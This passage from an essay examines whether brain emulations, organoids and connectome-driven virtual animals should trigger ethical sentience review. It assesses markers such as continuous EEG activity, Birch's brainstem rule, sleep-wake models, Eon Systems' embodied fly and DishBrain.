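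### Narrower signatures

Continuous activity looks more promising than rhythm as a landmark, because the waking EEG becomes continuous at about 30 weeks of gestation, and the landmark would exclude the organoids, which still had silences between bursts. But it would include the third setting in Brunel's table. *Six networks on a universal neuromorphic computing substrate* (2012) reports the same steady, irregular state in a version with only 125 neurons on electronic hardware. Continuous activity in these networks depends on constant outside input, so the landmark would mostly detect the modeller's choice of input. It would also miss a healthy newborn in quiet sleep, whose EEG can still be intermittent.

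Some neuroscientists think that the brain coordinates distant regions by coupling the strength of fast activity to the phase of a slow rhythm. Trujillo and colleagues found such coupling in their organoids, where activity above 100 cycles per second rose and fell with the slow wave during bursts. Gao thought that it "almost has to be" there. The fast signal is largely a proxy for spikes, and the slow wave most likely comes from currents that the same spikes produce. Some kind of coupling can also arise without a real brain. At certain settings, Brunel's theory gives a rhythm of 60 cycles per second superimposed on one of 15.

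Reviewers could look for a range of rhythms. *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics* describes a simulation by Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman that modeled the entire human cortex using simplified neurons. It produced delta, alpha and beta waves similar to those in people, along with self-sustaining spontaneous activity. Its activity resembled human EEG more closely than any organoid's has, but its wiring within the cortex came from cats and its long-range connections from brain scans, so it was not a copy of anyone's brain.

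The organoids' activity also became less regular with age. Random timing also produces a coefficient of variation near 1, so a board could be wrong to take growing irregularity as a sign of maturity. Trujillo and colleagues could not explain the change, but suggested that small differences between organoids or their position on the electrodes might contribute.

The regression itself would be even less suitable for emulations. An emulated adult brain that behaved like the original would produce no preterm bursts for it to use. The regression would also assign a plausible gestational age to a short program that emitted bursts at the right intervals.

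A change of state would be more informative if the modeller had not caused it. *A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics* reports that networks of simple neurons can show both waking-like activity and the slow waves of sleep, provided that each neuron becomes harder to fire after it has been active. Brunel's network and the Blue Brain microcircuit also have more than one state, but they switch between states when somebody changes a setting, whereas in an animal brainstem circuits make that change.

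## Sleep–wake cycling: Birch's brainstem rule

The brainstem joins the rest of the brain to the spinal cord, and the midbrain forms its upper end. Cells along its length, called the reticular activating system, keep the rest of the brain aroused, and animals depend on them to move between sleep and waking. Birch has based a rule for neural organoids on the brainstem. He worded it to include artificial substitutes, so a review board could try to apply it to software.

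### The argument from brain death

Doctors test for brain death by looking for the permanent loss of brainstem function, and they do not have to show that every brain cell has died. Once they establish this loss, they can legally remove organs from registered donors. Birch observes that such a patient would not be sentient on any of the positions from R1 to R5, so theorists who disagree about much else can agree on this case.

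Merker and other midbrain theorists think that mechanisms at the top of the brainstem help constitute experience. Theorists who place experience in the cortex usually think the brainstem only enables it, much as a power cable enables a computer to run a program.

This agreement supports a negative claim, that a human without a working brainstem feels nothing. Birch's rule makes a positive claim, and he needs only the midbrain theories to support it. On those theories, a working brainstem may be enough for sentience without any cortex. Many theorists reject this, but support from one position in the range is enough to make a system a sentience candidate. Under the rule, a neural organoid of any size is a candidate if it develops a working brainstem, including the midbrain, or grows nerve fibres into one, and that brainstem regulates arousal and produces sleep–wake cycles. A functional equivalent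 of a brainstem, "even if artificial", would also suffice.

Laboratories have made some progress on both routes. One organoid spontaneously grew optic vesicles, the forerunners of eyes. Others, after a year in culture, grew fibres into a piece of mouse spinal cord and made the attached muscle contract. Birch imagines a later experiment that uses a living mouse's whole brainstem in place of the spinal cord. He thinks consistency would require treating the result as a sentience candidate, because people with hydranencephaly, who are born without most of their cortex, are candidates too.

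Birch does not claim that an organoid with sleep–wake cycles is sentient, since the midbrain theories may be wrong. He also does not claim that one without them is safe, because on a cortical theory a large enough piece of cortex might become a sentience candidate by some other route.

Birch accepts, as a starting point, the objection that organoids are tissue and only whole organisms feel, because neuroscientists have kept slices of cortex alive for years without anyone worrying about their welfare. But he denies that this settles the matter. Destroying the brainstem ends sentience in an animal, and nobody has comparable grounds for thinking that removing the body while leaving the brainstem intact would do the same. An organoid with a working brainstem would be much the same kind of system as that bodiless brain, except that it would be grown in that form.

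Birch cites phantom pain to answer another objection, that something with no body cannot be hurt. In phantom pain, the brain's pain mechanisms become active without any physical stimulus. An organoid might develop pain pathways that its surroundings activate unpredictably. An emulation without a body would face a similar risk, since modellers often replace missing input with random signals, some of which could reach the pathways for pain, thirst or cold.

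### A sleep cycle in one variable

Software can produce a sleep–wake cycle without simulating a brain. The best-known model of sleep timing comes from Alexander Borbély of the University of Zurich. In *The two‐process model of sleep regulation*, Borbély (2022) recalls the animal experiments behind it. The animals' EEG slow waves were strongest at the start of their 12-hour light period and then declined, and sleep deprivation made them stronger than usual. In people, slow waves decline exponentially during sleep.

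Borbély proposed in 1982 that sleep pressure, or process S, builds up during waking and falls during sleep, while a daily clock, process C, runs regardless of whether the animal sleeps. The clock sits in the suprachiasmatic nucleus, a small region of the hypothalamus. Rats with damage to this region still had a rebound of slow waves after losing sleep, according to *The Influence of Circadian Rhythms on Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (tDCS) Effects*, so sleep pressure does not depend on the clock. In 1984 Serge Daan, Domien Beersma and Borbély added two thresholds, as *The complexity and commonness of the two-process model of sleep regulation* explains. The animal falls asleep when sleep pressure rises to the upper threshold and wakes when it falls to the lower one.

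Let *S*<sub>0</sub> be the pressure when a period of waking or sleep begins, and *t* the number of hours since then. With a maximum pressure of 1, the model needs two equations:

- awake: *S* = 1 − (1 − *S*<sub>0</sub>) e<sup>−*t*/τ<sub>w</sub></sup>
- asleep: *S* = *S*<sub>0</sub> e<sup>−*t*/τ<sub>s</sub></sup>

The time constants τ<sub>w</sub> and τ<sub>s</sub> set how fast the pressure rises and falls. For example, with τ<sub>w</sub> at 20 hours, τ<sub>s</sub> at 4.5 hours, and the thresholds at 0.1 and 0.6, the program behaves as follows.

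| Hours since waking | What happens | Sleep pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | wakes | 0.10 |
| 8 | still awake | 0.40 |
| 16.2 | reaches the upper threshold and falls asleep | 0.60 |
| 20.2 | still asleep | 0.25 |
| 24.3 | reaches the lower threshold and wakes | 0.10 |

The program sleeps for about eight hours in every 24 without a clock. If the user keeps it awake for an extra 24 hours, sleep pressure reaches 0.88 and the next sleep lasts 9.8 hours instead of 8.1. The program recovers only part of the lost sleep, as a person does after a sleepless night.

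A programmer adds the clock by making both thresholds rise and fall with a 24-hour sine wave. If the wave moves them by 0.1 either way, the upper threshold ranges from 0.5 to 0.7. Starting from a sleep pressure of 0.1, the sleeper would fall asleep after 11.8 hours if the pressure reached the threshold at its lowest, and after 22 hours if it reached the threshold at its highest. The clock can hold the 24.3-hour cycle to exactly 24 hours.

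The two-process model fits in about ten lines of code. It is a serious account of sleep timing that researchers have tested on people for forty years. Dijk (2026), in *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model*, found results that agree with it and others that do not. But no theory in Birch's range implies that one number moving between two thresholds is sentient. A board that looked only for alternating periods labelled "sleep" and "wake" would get a false trigger from the model.

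### Switching a model cortex between sleep and waking

In a second group of models, the neurons' activity itself changes between waking and sleep. Potassium ions constantly leak out of a neuron and pull its voltage down, away from the threshold for firing. In a waking brain, acetylcholine and other chemicals reduce this leak. During deep sleep the leak increases and cortical neurons alternate between active and silent periods, producing the slow waves in the EEG.

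In 2005 Sean Hill and Giulio Tononi published a model of parts of two visual areas of the cortex and the matching parts of the thalamus. It has more than 65,000 neurons, according to *Sleep Modelling across Physiological Levels*. In its waking mode the neurons fire irregularly and respond selectively to visual patterns. When the modellers increase the potassium leak, the network shifts to slow oscillations. A sodium current that flows near the firing threshold starts each active period, and connections between cortical neurons spread it. Potassium currents that build up with activity, along with weakening synapses, then end it. The model has no mechanism that controls when it sleeps, so Hill and Tononi change the settings themselves.

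Later models work in the same way. *Emergent effects of synaptic connectivity* (2024) describes a large network based on the human brain. To put it to sleep, the modellers raised the leak setting of the main excitatory neurons from 0.15 to 0.5 and more than tripled the strength of the synapses between them. In *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?*, the settings are named after brain chemicals, and the modellers set acetylcholine and histamine lower and GABA higher in sleep than in waking.

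Even a network of three model neurons can produce rhythms resembling sleep, waking and the transition between them. *Presence of a Chaotic Region at the Sleep-Wake Transition* (Paul, Cauller and Llano, 2016) describes such a network, with one neuron in the thalamus, one in the thin layer around it and one in the cortex. *Computational Modeling of Information Propagation during the Sleep–Waking Cycle* describes a model with no individual neurons that switches from sleep-like to wake-like activity when two parameters are reduced.

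Someone could join the two kinds of program by having the sleep pressure from Borbély's equations control the potassium leak in Hill and Tononi's network. A patch of model cortex would then fall asleep every evening and wake every morning, and its neurons would change their behaviour each time. Whether this meets the brainstem rule depends on what counts as a functional equivalent of a brainstem.

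If the equivalent only has to regulate arousal, the timer qualifies. But the rule rests on the midbrain theories, and the timer performs none of the functions those theories assign to the midbrain, such as combining information about the body and its surroundings. Birch treats cycles as signs that the conditions Panksepp, Merker and Solms consider sufficient are probably in place. That inference is reasonable for an organoid that has grown a brainstem, but software can have the cycles without those conditions, so a board should require a substitute for the midbrain as well as a timer.

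The timer could still matter if the cortical theories are right. If the brainstem contributes to consciousness only by keeping the cortex in its waking state, a timer that does the same may be an adequate replacement. Few people would worry about adding a timer to a model of two patches of visual cortex, but adding one to a complete and faithful model of the cortex would remove one of the main reasons cortical theorists have for thinking the model feels nothing. Birch advises caution about artificial systems that coordinate cortical activity in organoids. The same caution makes sense here, although the reason for it comes from R2 and R3, not from the midbrain.

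### Models of the arousal system

Other models include the brain regions that control sleep, though in very simple form. *Mathematical Models for Sleep-Wake Dynamics* describes one by Andrew Phillips and Peter Robinson, which models two groups of neurons. One group promotes waking and releases chemicals such as noradrenaline and serotonin. The other promotes sleep and lies in the ventrolateral preoptic area (VLPO), part of the hypothalamus. Each group, when active, inhibits the other. *A Physiologically Based Model of Orexinergic Stabilization of Sleep and Wake* compares this to a flip-flop, an electronic circuit that stays in one of two states until something switches it to the other.

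The model would stay asleep or awake forever if sleep pressure and the daily clock did not act on the VLPO. Rising sleep pressure excites the VLPO neurons until they overcome the waking group. During sleep the pressure falls, and the waking group eventually takes over again.

The waking group includes the locus coeruleus and dorsal raphe nucleus in the brainstem, and the tuberomammillary nucleus in the hypothalamus. Orexin, a chemical made in the hypothalamus, helps keep the group active. An emulation with a complete brainstem but no hypothalamus might therefore fail to cycle normally between sleep and waking, and its makers could not conclude from that failure that its midbrain was inactive.

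Phillips and Robinson represent each group of neurons by its average voltage. Their model names the parts correctly and gets the causes of each change of state roughly right, but a midbrain theorist would not accept that it contains a brainstem. For such a theorist, a program would meet the brainstem rule only if it copied the cells and connections of an animal's brainstem and midbrain, and the sleep–wake cycle arose from them. No existing mouse emulation could do this.

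An emulation built from an accurate wiring diagram might not produce a sleep–wake cycle either. The arousal nuclei act largely through noradrenaline, serotonin, histamine, dopamine and acetylcholine, which change how other neurons respond over seconds or minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum standard for a brain emulation does not require these signals, and existing models of the whole fly brain have no internal states such as tiredness. An emulated mouse brain built to that standard could have a complete midbrain and never sleep. A living mouse kept awake by an experimenter still feels, so the lack of a sleep cycle would be a poor reason to exempt the emulation from review. A board that used only sleep–wake cycles as its trigger would not review it.

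### Patients, simple animals and cultured neurons

Some people with severe brain injuries have sleep–wake cycles but show no sign of awareness. Doctors call this a prolonged disorder of consciousness, and the cycles distinguish it from a coma. If all these patients felt nothing, the cycles would be a false trigger in humans.

Kate Bainbridge's case, which Birch retells, is evidence that some unresponsive patients feel a great deal. At 26 she developed an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord and was unresponsive for about five months, though she still slept and woke. Medical staff gave her a breathing tube and a feeding tube without explaining either, because they presumed she was unconscious. After she had recovered enough to use a keyboard, she reported that she had been frightened, that suction through her mouth hurt, and that she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain.

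One case cannot show how many such patients are aware, but Birch proposes that clinicians assume a realistic possibility of feeling in every patient with a prolonged disorder of consciousness, and treat apparent signs of pain as signs of pain. This fits the brainstem rule's purpose of identifying systems that nobody can safely presume insentient. But Bainbridge had a human cortex as well as a working brainstem, so her experience does not show that the brainstem alone would have been enough.

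Some animals without a brainstem also seem to sleep, which makes sleep–wake cycling look less informative. Biologists identify sleep by behaviour. A sleeping animal is still and harder to rouse but can wake quickly, and it sleeps more after losing sleep. In 2000 two research groups reported that fruit flies meet these criteria. The worm *C. elegans* has a sleep-like state before each of its four moults, and a single neuron called RIS can bring it on. In 2017 Ravi Nath and colleagues reported that the upside-down jellyfish *Cassiopea*, which has a net of nerve cells but no brain, pulses more slowly at night, responds more slowly to disturbance, and is less active the next day if jets of water disturb it during the night.

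If sleep alone triggered review, a board would have to review a jellyfish model. The brainstem requirement excludes jellyfish, which fall outside Birch's whole range. Insects are harder to place, because a fly has no brainstem but its central complex may be an equivalent on R5. Birch counts adult insects as candidates but ranks nematode worms such as *C. elegans* lower, as investigation priorities, meaning that further research might show them to be candidates. His reasons do not depend on whether either animal sleeps.

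Even cultured neurons can enter a sleep-like state. In 2012 Valérie Hinard, Mehdi Tafti and colleagues grew neurons from mouse cortex in a dish and found that, once mature, they fired in bursts separated by pauses, much as in deep sleep. When the researchers added a mixture of the chemicals that keep an animal awake, the neurons' firing became irregular, but the bursts had returned by the next day.

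The experiment suggests that isolated cortical tissue settles into a sleep-like state and needs outside chemicals to leave it. The bursting organoids in San Diego may be doing the same. Slow waves in an emulation are therefore weak evidence of an arousal system. Sustained waking activity is better evidence, unless the modeller's settings produced it.

### Human cortex in a mouse

In September 2026, Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford reported mice in which human tissue filled most of the space the cortex usually occupies. The human cells live in an animal with a working brainstem, so the experiment comes close to the case in Birch's rule where an organoid grows fibres into a living brainstem.

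The group first bred mice that develop only 2 percent of a normal cortex and lack most of the hippocampus, according to Live Science's *Scientists shrank mice's brains and replaced the missing tissue with human 'organoids'*. Within a few days of the mice's birth, they injected about four human cortical organoids into the empty space. The tissue took hold about 90 percent of the time. Human neurons mature roughly 20 times more slowly than mouse neurons, and in earlier experiments the mouse cells had formed most of the connections before the human cells were ready. With most of the mouse cortex missing, the human cells had room and time to form connections.

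About three months later, the grafts made up more than 90 percent of the cortical tissue by volume, according to International Business Times' *Stanford Scientists Create 'Xenocortical' Mice With Human Brain Tissue*. Their fibres ran through the brainstem as far as the neck part of the spinal cord. NEPM's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026) puts the number of human neurons at about 4 million, compared with some 14 million mouse neurons removed. The human cells did not form the layers of a normal cortex.

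Mice without grafts walked almost normally but had subtle problems with fine movement, memory and social behaviour. Mice with grafts did better on memory tasks and in interactions with other mice. This suggests that the human tissue contributes to behaviour, and that much of a mouse's ordinary behaviour needs very little cortex. A midbrain theorist would expect mice to need so little cortex for ordinary behaviour, but this does not show that the mice without grafts had experiences.

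The brainstem rule adds nothing new about mice with human grafts, because the mouse was already a sentience candidate before the graft. Birch notes that animals with human grafts are clearly sentient because the host is, and that the hard question is how the new tissue alters the animal's abilities and welfare. The rule cannot distinguish a graft that adds nothing to the mouse's experience from one that worsens its suffering.

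An emulation project could run into the same problem if it added a detailed copy of a cortex to a model that already had a midbrain. The rule would have triggered a review when the project added the midbrain, but it would not trigger another for the cortex. A board would need to ask for a new review after each major addition.

The Stanford group chose a different stopping point, ending the experiments, according to NEPM, when the human cells were about six months old, before they could form a connection that researchers regard as a hallmark of consciousness. The thalamus and cortex are usually said to connect at about that age, although someone who thinks the midbrain is enough for consciousness would see no special reason to stop there. It is also uncertain how reliably the link forms only after six months in a rodent. The abstract of the group's 2022 rat study, reproduced by Stanford Health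 Care, reports that grafted human neurons received input from the thalamus and responded to sensory stimulation.

Nita Farahany, a Duke law professor who sat on the external ethics board, agrees with the decision to stop but wonders whether an animal on its way to consciousness already has interests that deserve protection. She would treat the mice with more care than ordinary ones. Pașca told Live Science that his group had seen no new properties emerge, and that he would not consider the same experiment in monkeys justified at present. The board could rely on a living animal's age in months, but a copied adult brain has no such age, so a project would have to show what its brainstem does.

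### What an emulation project would have to report

The most useful measurement would show whether the modelled brain produces the sleep–wake cycle or the program imposes it. A team could count the changes between sleep-like and waking-like activity in a simulated day, first with the arousal nuclei working and then with them silenced. All settings outside the modelled brain would have to stay fixed during both runs. The team would also have to state how it distinguished the two kinds of activity, for example by the strength of slow waves in the total spike count.

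Suppose, as an invented example, that an emulated mouse switches between sleep and wake 200 times in a run with its arousal nuclei and never in a run without them. Then the modelled brainstem is regulating arousal. If the mouse switches 200 times in both runs, something else is driving the cycle, and the reviewers should look for a timer in the code. If the mouse never switches in either run, they have learned nothing about whether it could be sentient.

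Two further runs would help to locate the cause. In one, based on the rat experiments on the suprachiasmatic nucleus, the team disables the clock and checks whether lost sleep still produces a rebound. In the other, the team briefly stimulates the waking nuclei while the model is in a sleep-like state and checks whether the cortex wakes.

Birch warns that designers may learn which features count as signs of sentience and build them in, and he would discount signs that someone has probably gamed. Sleep models present a milder form of this problem, since modellers have good scientific reasons to write a sleep schedule by hand. A board should discount a handwritten schedule whatever the modeller's reason for it.

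These tests take a lot of computing. At the speed of the Fugaku mouse cortex simulation, one simulated day would take 32 days. Mice sleep in short bouts, so an hour of simulated time might be enough to see several changes between sleep and waking, but simulating it would still take 32 hours.

The tests also need a running model, so they cannot determine which models need review before their first run. Before that run, an inspector could ask for a list of the brainstem, midbrain and hypothalamic cell groups in the model, the share of the animal's neurons in each group that the model includes, and whether it includes the slow chemical signals they use. The list should also name every variable that changes the neurons' settings over time. A model with a copied midbrain would go to review whether or not anyone expected it to sleep. Many brainstem models would not go to review, because researchers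 who study breathing or eye movements often model a single circuit without a midbrain.

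## Closed-loop embodiment: a fly brain in a virtual body

A working midbrain helps an animal turn towards food, avoid danger and look after its body. An emulated midbrain can do none of this without a body, and modellers have begun to build virtual bodies for fly brains. Connecting a neural system to a real or virtual body forms a closed loop, in which the system's output changes its later input. This landmark is easy to observe and comes early. An inspector can find the code that carries signals out of the network and back in, and the team has to write that code before the first run with a body. It is much less clear whether closing the loop has anything to do with experience.

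### Eon Systems' fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems, the startup that plans to emulate a mouse, released a video of a virtual fly. The fly walks through a sandpit towards food, stops to clean dust from its antennae, walks on and eats.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the system joins three existing models. The brain is the 2024 model by Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, with about 140,000 point neurons and roughly 50 million connections. A second model covers 64 types of visual neuron. The body, NeuroMechFly, has 87 joints and comes from an X-ray scan of a real fly, and a physics program calculates its forces and contacts. The loop has four parts:

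1. An event in the virtual world, such as contact with sugar, makes the matching sensory neurons fire.
2. The brain model computes its response over 15 milliseconds of simulated time.
3. The program reads the activity of a few chosen neurons and converts it into commands, such as a turn to the left.
4. The body carries out the commands for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses next.

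Most of the chosen neurons are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. Two types steer the fly, another sets its forward speed, and a small group starts grooming. Feeding depends on MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts.

Eon acknowledges the system's limits. Its engineers chose by hand how strongly each stimulus drives the sensory neurons and how much each descending neuron changes the movement. They read only a handful of the fly's over 1,000 descending neurons. Controllers trained to imitate real flies move the legs. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this in a living fly. Eon's model includes none of them. The visual neurons feed into the brain model but barely affect behaviour, and Eon calls their activity "decorative". The model also largely lacks learning,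 hormones and internal states such as hunger, so the virtual fly cannot become full and lose interest in sugar.

The public announcement gave a different impression. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, called the fly "a real uploaded animal". Michael Andregg, Eon's chief executive, credited it with 91 percent "behavior accuracy" without explaining the measure. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* repeated the claim with little criticism. The Decoder noted that Eon had released code for the brain model, which was not new, but not for its connection to the body, which was. Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, said he had warned the company not to announce an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*

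Andregg also wrote that nobody knows what the fly experiences, that Eon takes the possibility of experience seriously, and that it wants to give the fly a rich environment. A company that believes it has uploaded an animal has reason to ask for a review before the first run, even if critics dispute the upload claim.

### How much the body can hide

Preserving Hope argues that the video would look much the same if three rules replaced the connectome: groom if dusty, feed if touching sugar, and otherwise walk forward. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that NeuroMechFly's controllers can turn a noisy or badly timed signal into a neat step, so a viewer cannot tell whether the brain model is working. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, adds that the flickering neurons shown beside the fly came from the visual model, the part with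 the least influence on what the fly did.

According to *The embodied brain* (2026), NeuroMechFly's developers had already trained a controller to navigate rough ground by smell and sight without a whole-brain connectome.

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, tested how little the brain model has to resemble a fly's brain. They attached the connectome of the worm *C. elegans*, which has no legs, to a virtual fly. Signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body went to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. The worm's wiring stayed fixed. A separate artificial network learned by trial and error to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's leg joints, with rewards for matching the recorded movements of real flies. The virtual fly walked realistically.

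Brunton and colleagues call the result biologically meaningless. They think a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's connectome, because all the learning took place in the artificial network. They did not run that comparison, and a reviewer for the journal *eLife* asked them to. Another reviewer doubted that the result was meaningless, since worm circuits can produce rhythms and walking is rhythmic. That reviewer also asked how anyone could have recognised a bad model from its results if its makers had not known in advance that it was bad.

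The study does not show that Eon's fly would walk equally well with a random brain, because Eon's controllers learned separately from the brain model and take simpler commands. Srinivas Turaga, who studies fly connectomes at the Janelia Research Campus, however, suspects a random network would do as well, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. In the same article, Shiu accepts that Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggests calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

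The sphinx shows that a review board can't take realistic movement as a sign that a brain emulation is working. It walked convincingly in a closed loop even though its "brain" had the wrong species' wiring.

### Connectomes with a nerve cord

Two later projects used connectomes that include the nerve cord, so the network contained the fly's own leg motor neurons. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, built an untrained network of 172,433 neurons from a female fly. They first tested the network without a body on 15 pathways whose function biologists knew, and seven worked as expected. The signal for an escape jump failed to reach the jump muscle's motor neuron, because in a living fly it passes mainly through gap junctions, which the connectome leaves out.

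Minnick and colleagues then put the network in a virtual NeuroMechFly body. Smells and approaching objects drove the sensory neurons, and the leg motor neurons set the strength of the gait. Twenty simulated flies searched for 32 odour sources behind walls. With the measured wiring, they reached 95 percent of the sources. When the researchers shuffled each neuron's partners but kept its number of connections, the flies reached 18 percent. When the program replayed the leg commands with the senses switched off, they reached 2 percent. The researchers concluded that finding the odour required both the measured wiring and sensory feedback.

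In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the experiment and traced the navigation to a rule that Minnick's team had written by hand. The rule slows the legs on the side where the smell is stronger, which turns the fly towards it. The network contributes one number, the "valence", which compares the activity of neurons that favour approaching a smell with that of neurons that favour avoiding it. This number is calculated from firing rates, although "valence" usually refers to how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is.

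The rebuilt fly found 22.8 of the 32 sources on average. With the rule switched off, it found 1.9, no better than a fly that wandered at random. Muñoz Arias then fixed the valence at +1, so that the network's activity no longer affected it. The fly with the real wiring found 23.5 sources, the one with shuffled wiring found 22.9, and one with its centre for learning about smells disabled found 24.8. In the original experiment, the wiring mattered because it set the size of the valence, while the rule steered the fly.

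The rebuilt fly fell short of the 30.25 sources that Minnick and colleagues reported, and Muñoz Arias had to guess some details of their design. But the result of the comparison with a fixed valence is hard to explain if the network itself was navigating.

In separate experiments, Muñoz Arias ran the connectomes of one female and one male fly in virtual bodies. Sugar on the mouthparts made them extend, but sugar on the feet did not, although it does in living flies. When he pushed a leg joint, the leg's sensory neurons drove the muscles that resisted the push, and this reflex persisted under 39 of 40 changes to the simulated muscles and motors. The connectomes could not hold the body upright or coordinate its six legs. In free flight without a trained controller, the fly tipped past 45 degrees within a quarter of a second. He had to add engineered controllers for walking and stable flight,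 and the descending neurons could steer both.

A leg reflex is a closed loop, but it runs through the nerve cord, and none of Birch's five positions treats a spinal cord as sentient by itself. Such local loops may also account for much of what a living fly does. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, sensory neurons most strongly influence motor neurons in the same part of the body, and the central brain influences them only weakly. A team could therefore close many loops without involving any region that a theory links to insect experience.

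### DishBrain

Living neurons in a dish can also close a loop. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, grew cortical cells from mouse embryos or human stem cells on a chip covered with electrodes. They connected the chip to a simple version of the arcade game *Pong*, in which a paddle has to meet a moving ball. The dish held 800,000 cells, according to Monash University's *Brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong*.

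Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position through which of them were active and how fast they pulsed. Activity in two other areas of the culture moved the paddle, one up and the other down. If the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes pulsed together for a tenth of a second. If it missed, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball restarted in a random direction.

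The design comes from the free energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, a member of the team. It holds that any self-organising system acts to reduce the gap between the input it predicts and the input it receives. If this is right, the cells should change their activity to avoid the unpredictable stimulation that follows a miss.

Kagan and colleagues ran 399 sessions and compared average rally length in the first five minutes with that in the last fifteen. Rallies grew longer with mouse and human cells, but not with a chip that had no cells, with cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball, or with a simulation in which random noise moved the paddle. The human cells began worse than the empty chip and the noise, and ended slightly better than the mouse cells. The team also replaced the feedback with silence in some sessions and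 removed it in others. They concluded that structured feedback in a closed loop is important for learning over time.

The paper's title says that the neurons "exhibit sentience", but the text uses the weak definition that Birch warns against, which requires only adaptive responses to stimuli, not feeling.

Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) challenged the claim that a single layer of cortical neurons had shown intelligent and sentient behaviour in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, a letter with 30 signatories. They called the scientific community's negative reaction legitimate. Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had meant "sentient" in a deflationary, technical sense, much as their theory uses "surprise" for a quantity in information theory. They suggested that papers include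 glossaries and agreed that misunderstandings should not drive ethical debate. Kagan also told Scientific American that the cells show no signs of consciousness.

The reply settles what the team meant, but defining terms does not resolve the problem raised in *Playing Brains* (Milford, Shaw and Starke, 2023). *Playing Brains* argues that, under the neuroscientific assumptions of DishBrain's makers, the design may risk causing artificial suffering. A possible reason is that the experimenters chose the feedback after a miss because they expected the cells to act to avoid it. Avoiding a stimulus is not the same as suffering from it, though, and a flat layer of cortical cells has no thalamus, midbrain or brainstem. None of Birch's five positions gives much reason to think the cells feel anything.

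A later study from the same line of work, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, compares how much practice such cultures need to improve with how much is needed by deep reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that trained the sphinx's legs. Whether this kind of learning is evidence of experience is a separate question from whether the closed loop is evidence of it.

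### Why a body might matter

Antonio Damasio and Anil Seth have each developed a theory that connects feeling with the regulation of the body, and Mark Solms's midbrain theory has much in common with theirs. A brain has to keep temperature, blood sugar, oxygen and other quantities within the range that the body can survive. On these accounts, hunger, breathlessness and pain are how an animal registers that something is going wrong. A system with no such quantities to protect would also, on these accounts, have no basis for feeling good or bad, even if it had legs and a virtual sandpit to walk in.

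Merker's midbrain theory starts from the problems a moving animal faces. Its own movements shift everything it sees, it can pursue only one target at a time, and the best target depends on what its body needs. He argues that the upper brainstem combines information about the animal's surroundings, possible actions and needs, and that this combined picture is the basic form of experience. Barron and Klein make a similar case for the central complex in insects.

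Minnick and colleagues' results show why a board should look at the central complex as well as the loop. Before adding the body, they stimulated each region of their network in turn, and several parts of the central complex produced no response anywhere else. Most of the output from those parts is inhibitory, so it had no effect in a silent network, where there was no activity to reduce. One type of neuron that carries steering signals out of the central complex did affect the legs when the team stimulated it directly. But an emulated fly can walk to food while the central complex, the structure that matters most on R5, does little.

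On other lists of requirements, a closed loop with a body is one item among several. *AI systems must not confuse users about their sentience or moral status* reports Chalmers's view that senses, a body, models of the world and the self, recurrent processing, a global workspace and unified goals would together be enough for sentience on several leading theories.

### Loops without experience, and experience without loops

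A thermostat closes a loop by measuring a room's temperature, switching on the heating, and measuring the temperature again. The Carboncopies Foundation compares Eon's demonstration to a Braitenberg vehicle, a toy whose sensors connect to its wheels so that it steers towards a light. A robot vacuum cleaner even regulates its own battery charge by returning to its dock when the battery runs low. Hardly anyone thinks that these machines feel anything, so a rule that required ethical review of every closed-loop system would produce a huge number of false triggers.

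Hobbyists have already connected a whole fly connectome to a body in a closed loop. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a program that runs the male fly's 166,700 neurons on a home computer. A webcam supplies vision, the leg motor neurons drive a small walking machine, and the machine's motion sensors feed back into the fly's senses of balance and leg position. Anyone who accepts R5 and thinks software can be sentient might want to review the connectome itself, since the walking machine adds very little to the case for review.

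An adult brain can also have experiences when the loop between its senses and actions is broken. In vivid dreams the brainstem blocks most commands to the muscles, and the sleeper takes in little from outside, yet the dreamer may be terrified. Patients who wake during surgery under a paralysing drug can feel pain while unable to move.

Defenders of the bodily theories can reply that dreamers and paralysed patients still have bodies. Their brains still control the heartbeat and receive signals from the gut and lungs, and those brains developed in a body that moved. This reply answers the examples, but it leaves open whether a brain needs a body at every moment or only needs to have had one. If it only needs to have had one, a copied adult brain could feel something without a body, because its wiring would have formed in one. Birch reaches a similar conclusion about a living brain that has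 lost its body but kept its brainstem.

The absence of a closed loop is therefore a poor reason to exempt an emulation from review. A copied mouse brain with no body might be insentient, or it might be in roughly the position of a patient who is awake and paralysed. Leaving out the body can also give the brain false signals about the body's state. Nerve endings in the stomach wall fire more when the stomach is full, so if the model sets their firing to zero, the brain receives the signal of an empty stomach.

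Requiring ethical review only for embodied emulations would also give teams a reason to leave out the body. If the emulated animal can feel, a well-made body could improve its condition by supplying the input its brain evolved to receive. A better rule would require review of any emulation that includes a copied midbrain or central complex, whether or not it has a body, and have the team explain why it included or omitted one.

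### Measuring a loop by degrees

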